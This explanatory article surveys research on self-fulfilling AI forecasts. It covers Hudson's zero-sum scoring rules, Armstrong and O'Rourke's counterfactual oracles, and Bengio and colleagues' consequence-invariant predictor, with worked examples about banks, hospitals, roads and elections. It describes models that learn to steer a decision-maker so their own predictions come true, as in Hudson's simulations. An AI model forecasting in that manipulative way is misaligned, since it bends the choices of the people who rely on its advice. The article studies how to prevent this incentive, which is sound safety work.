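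Hudson makes forecasters compete by scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals. Suppose two forecasters both say that surgery works for 20% of patients, and the hospital goes by the more favourable forecast for each treatment. If one of them instead tells the truth, the hospital chooses surgery. The honest forecaster then has an average squared error of 0.25 and the other has 0.34, so the honest one scores 0.09. Steering the hospital towards the drug would make forecasting equally easier for both, so neither would gain. Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only such zero-sum rules can ensure that the hospital chooses the best treatment.

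In Hudson's simulations, a decision-maker chose among eight actions on a model's advice. A model trained without competition became better at predicting the outcomes of the actions it led the decision-maker to choose, but worse at predicting the outcomes of actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When models were trained with competition, both their accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

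The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If two copies of a model share the same mistake, both score zero and the scores don't reveal it. The options also have to be detailed enough. Hudson imagines a professor who asks which restaurant to choose but not which dish. A forecast that the professor will dislike the meal could lead the professor to order a cheap dish, making the forecast come true. Competition also does little to help commuters, because no single decision-maker chooses how many of them switch roads.

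### Oracles whose answers go unread

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" whose reward never depends on what people do with its answers. Occasionally, at random, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. At all other times people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. In symbols,

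reward = I × S(outcome, answer)

where S is a proper scoring rule and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it. The oracle does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads the forecast.

That forecast may be wrong once people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the network correctly learned to predict 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

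The problem is worse for self-defeating advice. A counterfactual oracle would forecast 44 minutes for road B every morning, because that is how long B takes if nobody hears the forecast. The recommendation based on that forecast would be the original tip to take road B.

The design is much better suited to warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want predictions that will prove false because we act on them. A counterfactual oracle would give the sepsis patients' risk as 40%, the figure for patients whose doctors receive no warning. But the hospital would have to hide some warnings to train it, and some of the patients whose warnings were hidden might come to harm. The paper describes a variant in which answers go unread only inside the oracle's model of the world. No real patient has to go without a warning, but the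 accuracy of the forecast depends on the accuracy of that model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also restrict which questions people can ask. An automatic system must be able to check the answer, and if one oracle's answer stays hidden, people must not put the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise, the first oracle might predict the effects of the second one's answer.

### Predictors with no stake in the result

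More recent proposals let a system forecast the effects of its answers without rewarding it for those effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate probabilities and have no goals of its own. One intended safeguard was that each question has only one correct probability given the same data, so the system could not choose an answer for its effects. The bank example complicates this, because forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct once published.

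Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, deal with this by separating prediction from publication:

1. For each figure q that the system could publish, the predictor estimates the probability of the event if the system does publish q.
2. A separate program looks for figures that equal the resulting estimate.
3. If there are several, the program chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the least harmful. If there are none, it can choose the figure that comes closest.
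4. The program withholds the answer if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too far.

The fourth step uses log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harm. If the bank has a 20% chance of a run when the newspaper publishes nothing, the log-odds are −1.4. Publishing 90% would raise them to 2.2, and publishing 10% would lower them to −2.2. A program that limits the increase to 1 could therefore publish 10% but not 90%.

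The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and its training doesn't reward it for what happens after people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training. This method avoids the main weakness of the counterfactual oracle, because the predictor can still account for its own influence as a fact about the world.

They illustrate the idea with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. A forecast of "up" makes "up" more likely, within limits, so a forecaster could push the number towards 10 by forecasting "up" whenever it was below 10 and "down" whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't favour 10 over −10, because if we swapped up and down throughout the example, its forecasts would have to swap too. It could still hold the number near 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged.

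Bengio and colleagues also give a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both are small, but the theorem only establishes what follows if they are. They leave some of the design unspecified, including how to prepare the data, and note that consequence-invariance is hard to check from a system's answers.

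The rule for withholding answers relies on silence being safe. Withholding a sepsis warning clearly isn't, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis. Commercial pressure could also bring back the incentive that the training removes. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways manipulative forecasting could emerge without anyone training for it. If newspapers kept whichever forecaster had the best record, they would favour one that made its own predictions come true.

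### Who may choose the outcome

An adviser with little influence has little to gain from manipulation. If the bank's customers could consult many forecasters, each with only a slight effect on them, each forecaster's L would be close to 0. At L = 0.02, the limit for squared error puts the best-scoring forecast within one percentage point of the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly show that a prediction market ends up near an honest forecast when each trader has little weight.

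In 2022, Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this influence, which they called performative power. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour or data that a platform could cause by changing what its algorithm does:

performative power = the largest value, over the platform's possible actions, of the average distance between what people do now and what they would do then

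For example, suppose 60 of 100 commuters always follow a navigation app, which now sends 30 of them down each of two roads. The other 40 never change their route. If a changed route counts as a distance of 1, the app has its largest possible effect when it makes its two groups of followers swap roads. That changes 60 routes, so its performative power is 60/100 = 0.6. An app with only 10 such followers would have a performative power of 0.1.

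Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect the measure with steering and suggest that it could help antitrust investigators, who need to know how much power a digital platform has. An investigator can estimate the measure from experiments on how people respond, without first defining the market the platform competes in.

Performative power measures how much a platform could influence people, but not whether that influence would be good for them. The app in the example has the same power whether it relieves a traffic jam or causes one. Because the measure is an average, it can also hide small shifts that have large consequences. A forecaster who could change the published chance of a run by only two points might still determine whether the bank fails if the current figure was 59%. The measure captures this effect only if the investigator counts the withdrawals that follow people's first reactions, as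 well as the reactions themselves.

Almost everyone would want the newspaper to publish the forecast that saves the bank, but the choice is harder in an election. Suppose the bandwagon effect is so strong that a candidate would get 45% of the vote after a forecast of 45%, and 55% after a forecast of 55%. A pollster who knows this can choose the winner without publishing anything false. Staying silent doesn't make the pollster neutral, because silence also leads to some result. The pollster could publish both figures and explain the effect, but voters would then react to the explanation.

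Bengio and colleagues say that people should decide what counts as harm, a question they call important and very difficult and do not resolve. Their audited rules would at least make the choice visible. An auditor could check whether the pollster had followed a published rule, such as always choosing the forecast closest to the previous result. But that rule would favour whichever party did better last time, and the auditor would have no technical grounds for deciding whether it should.
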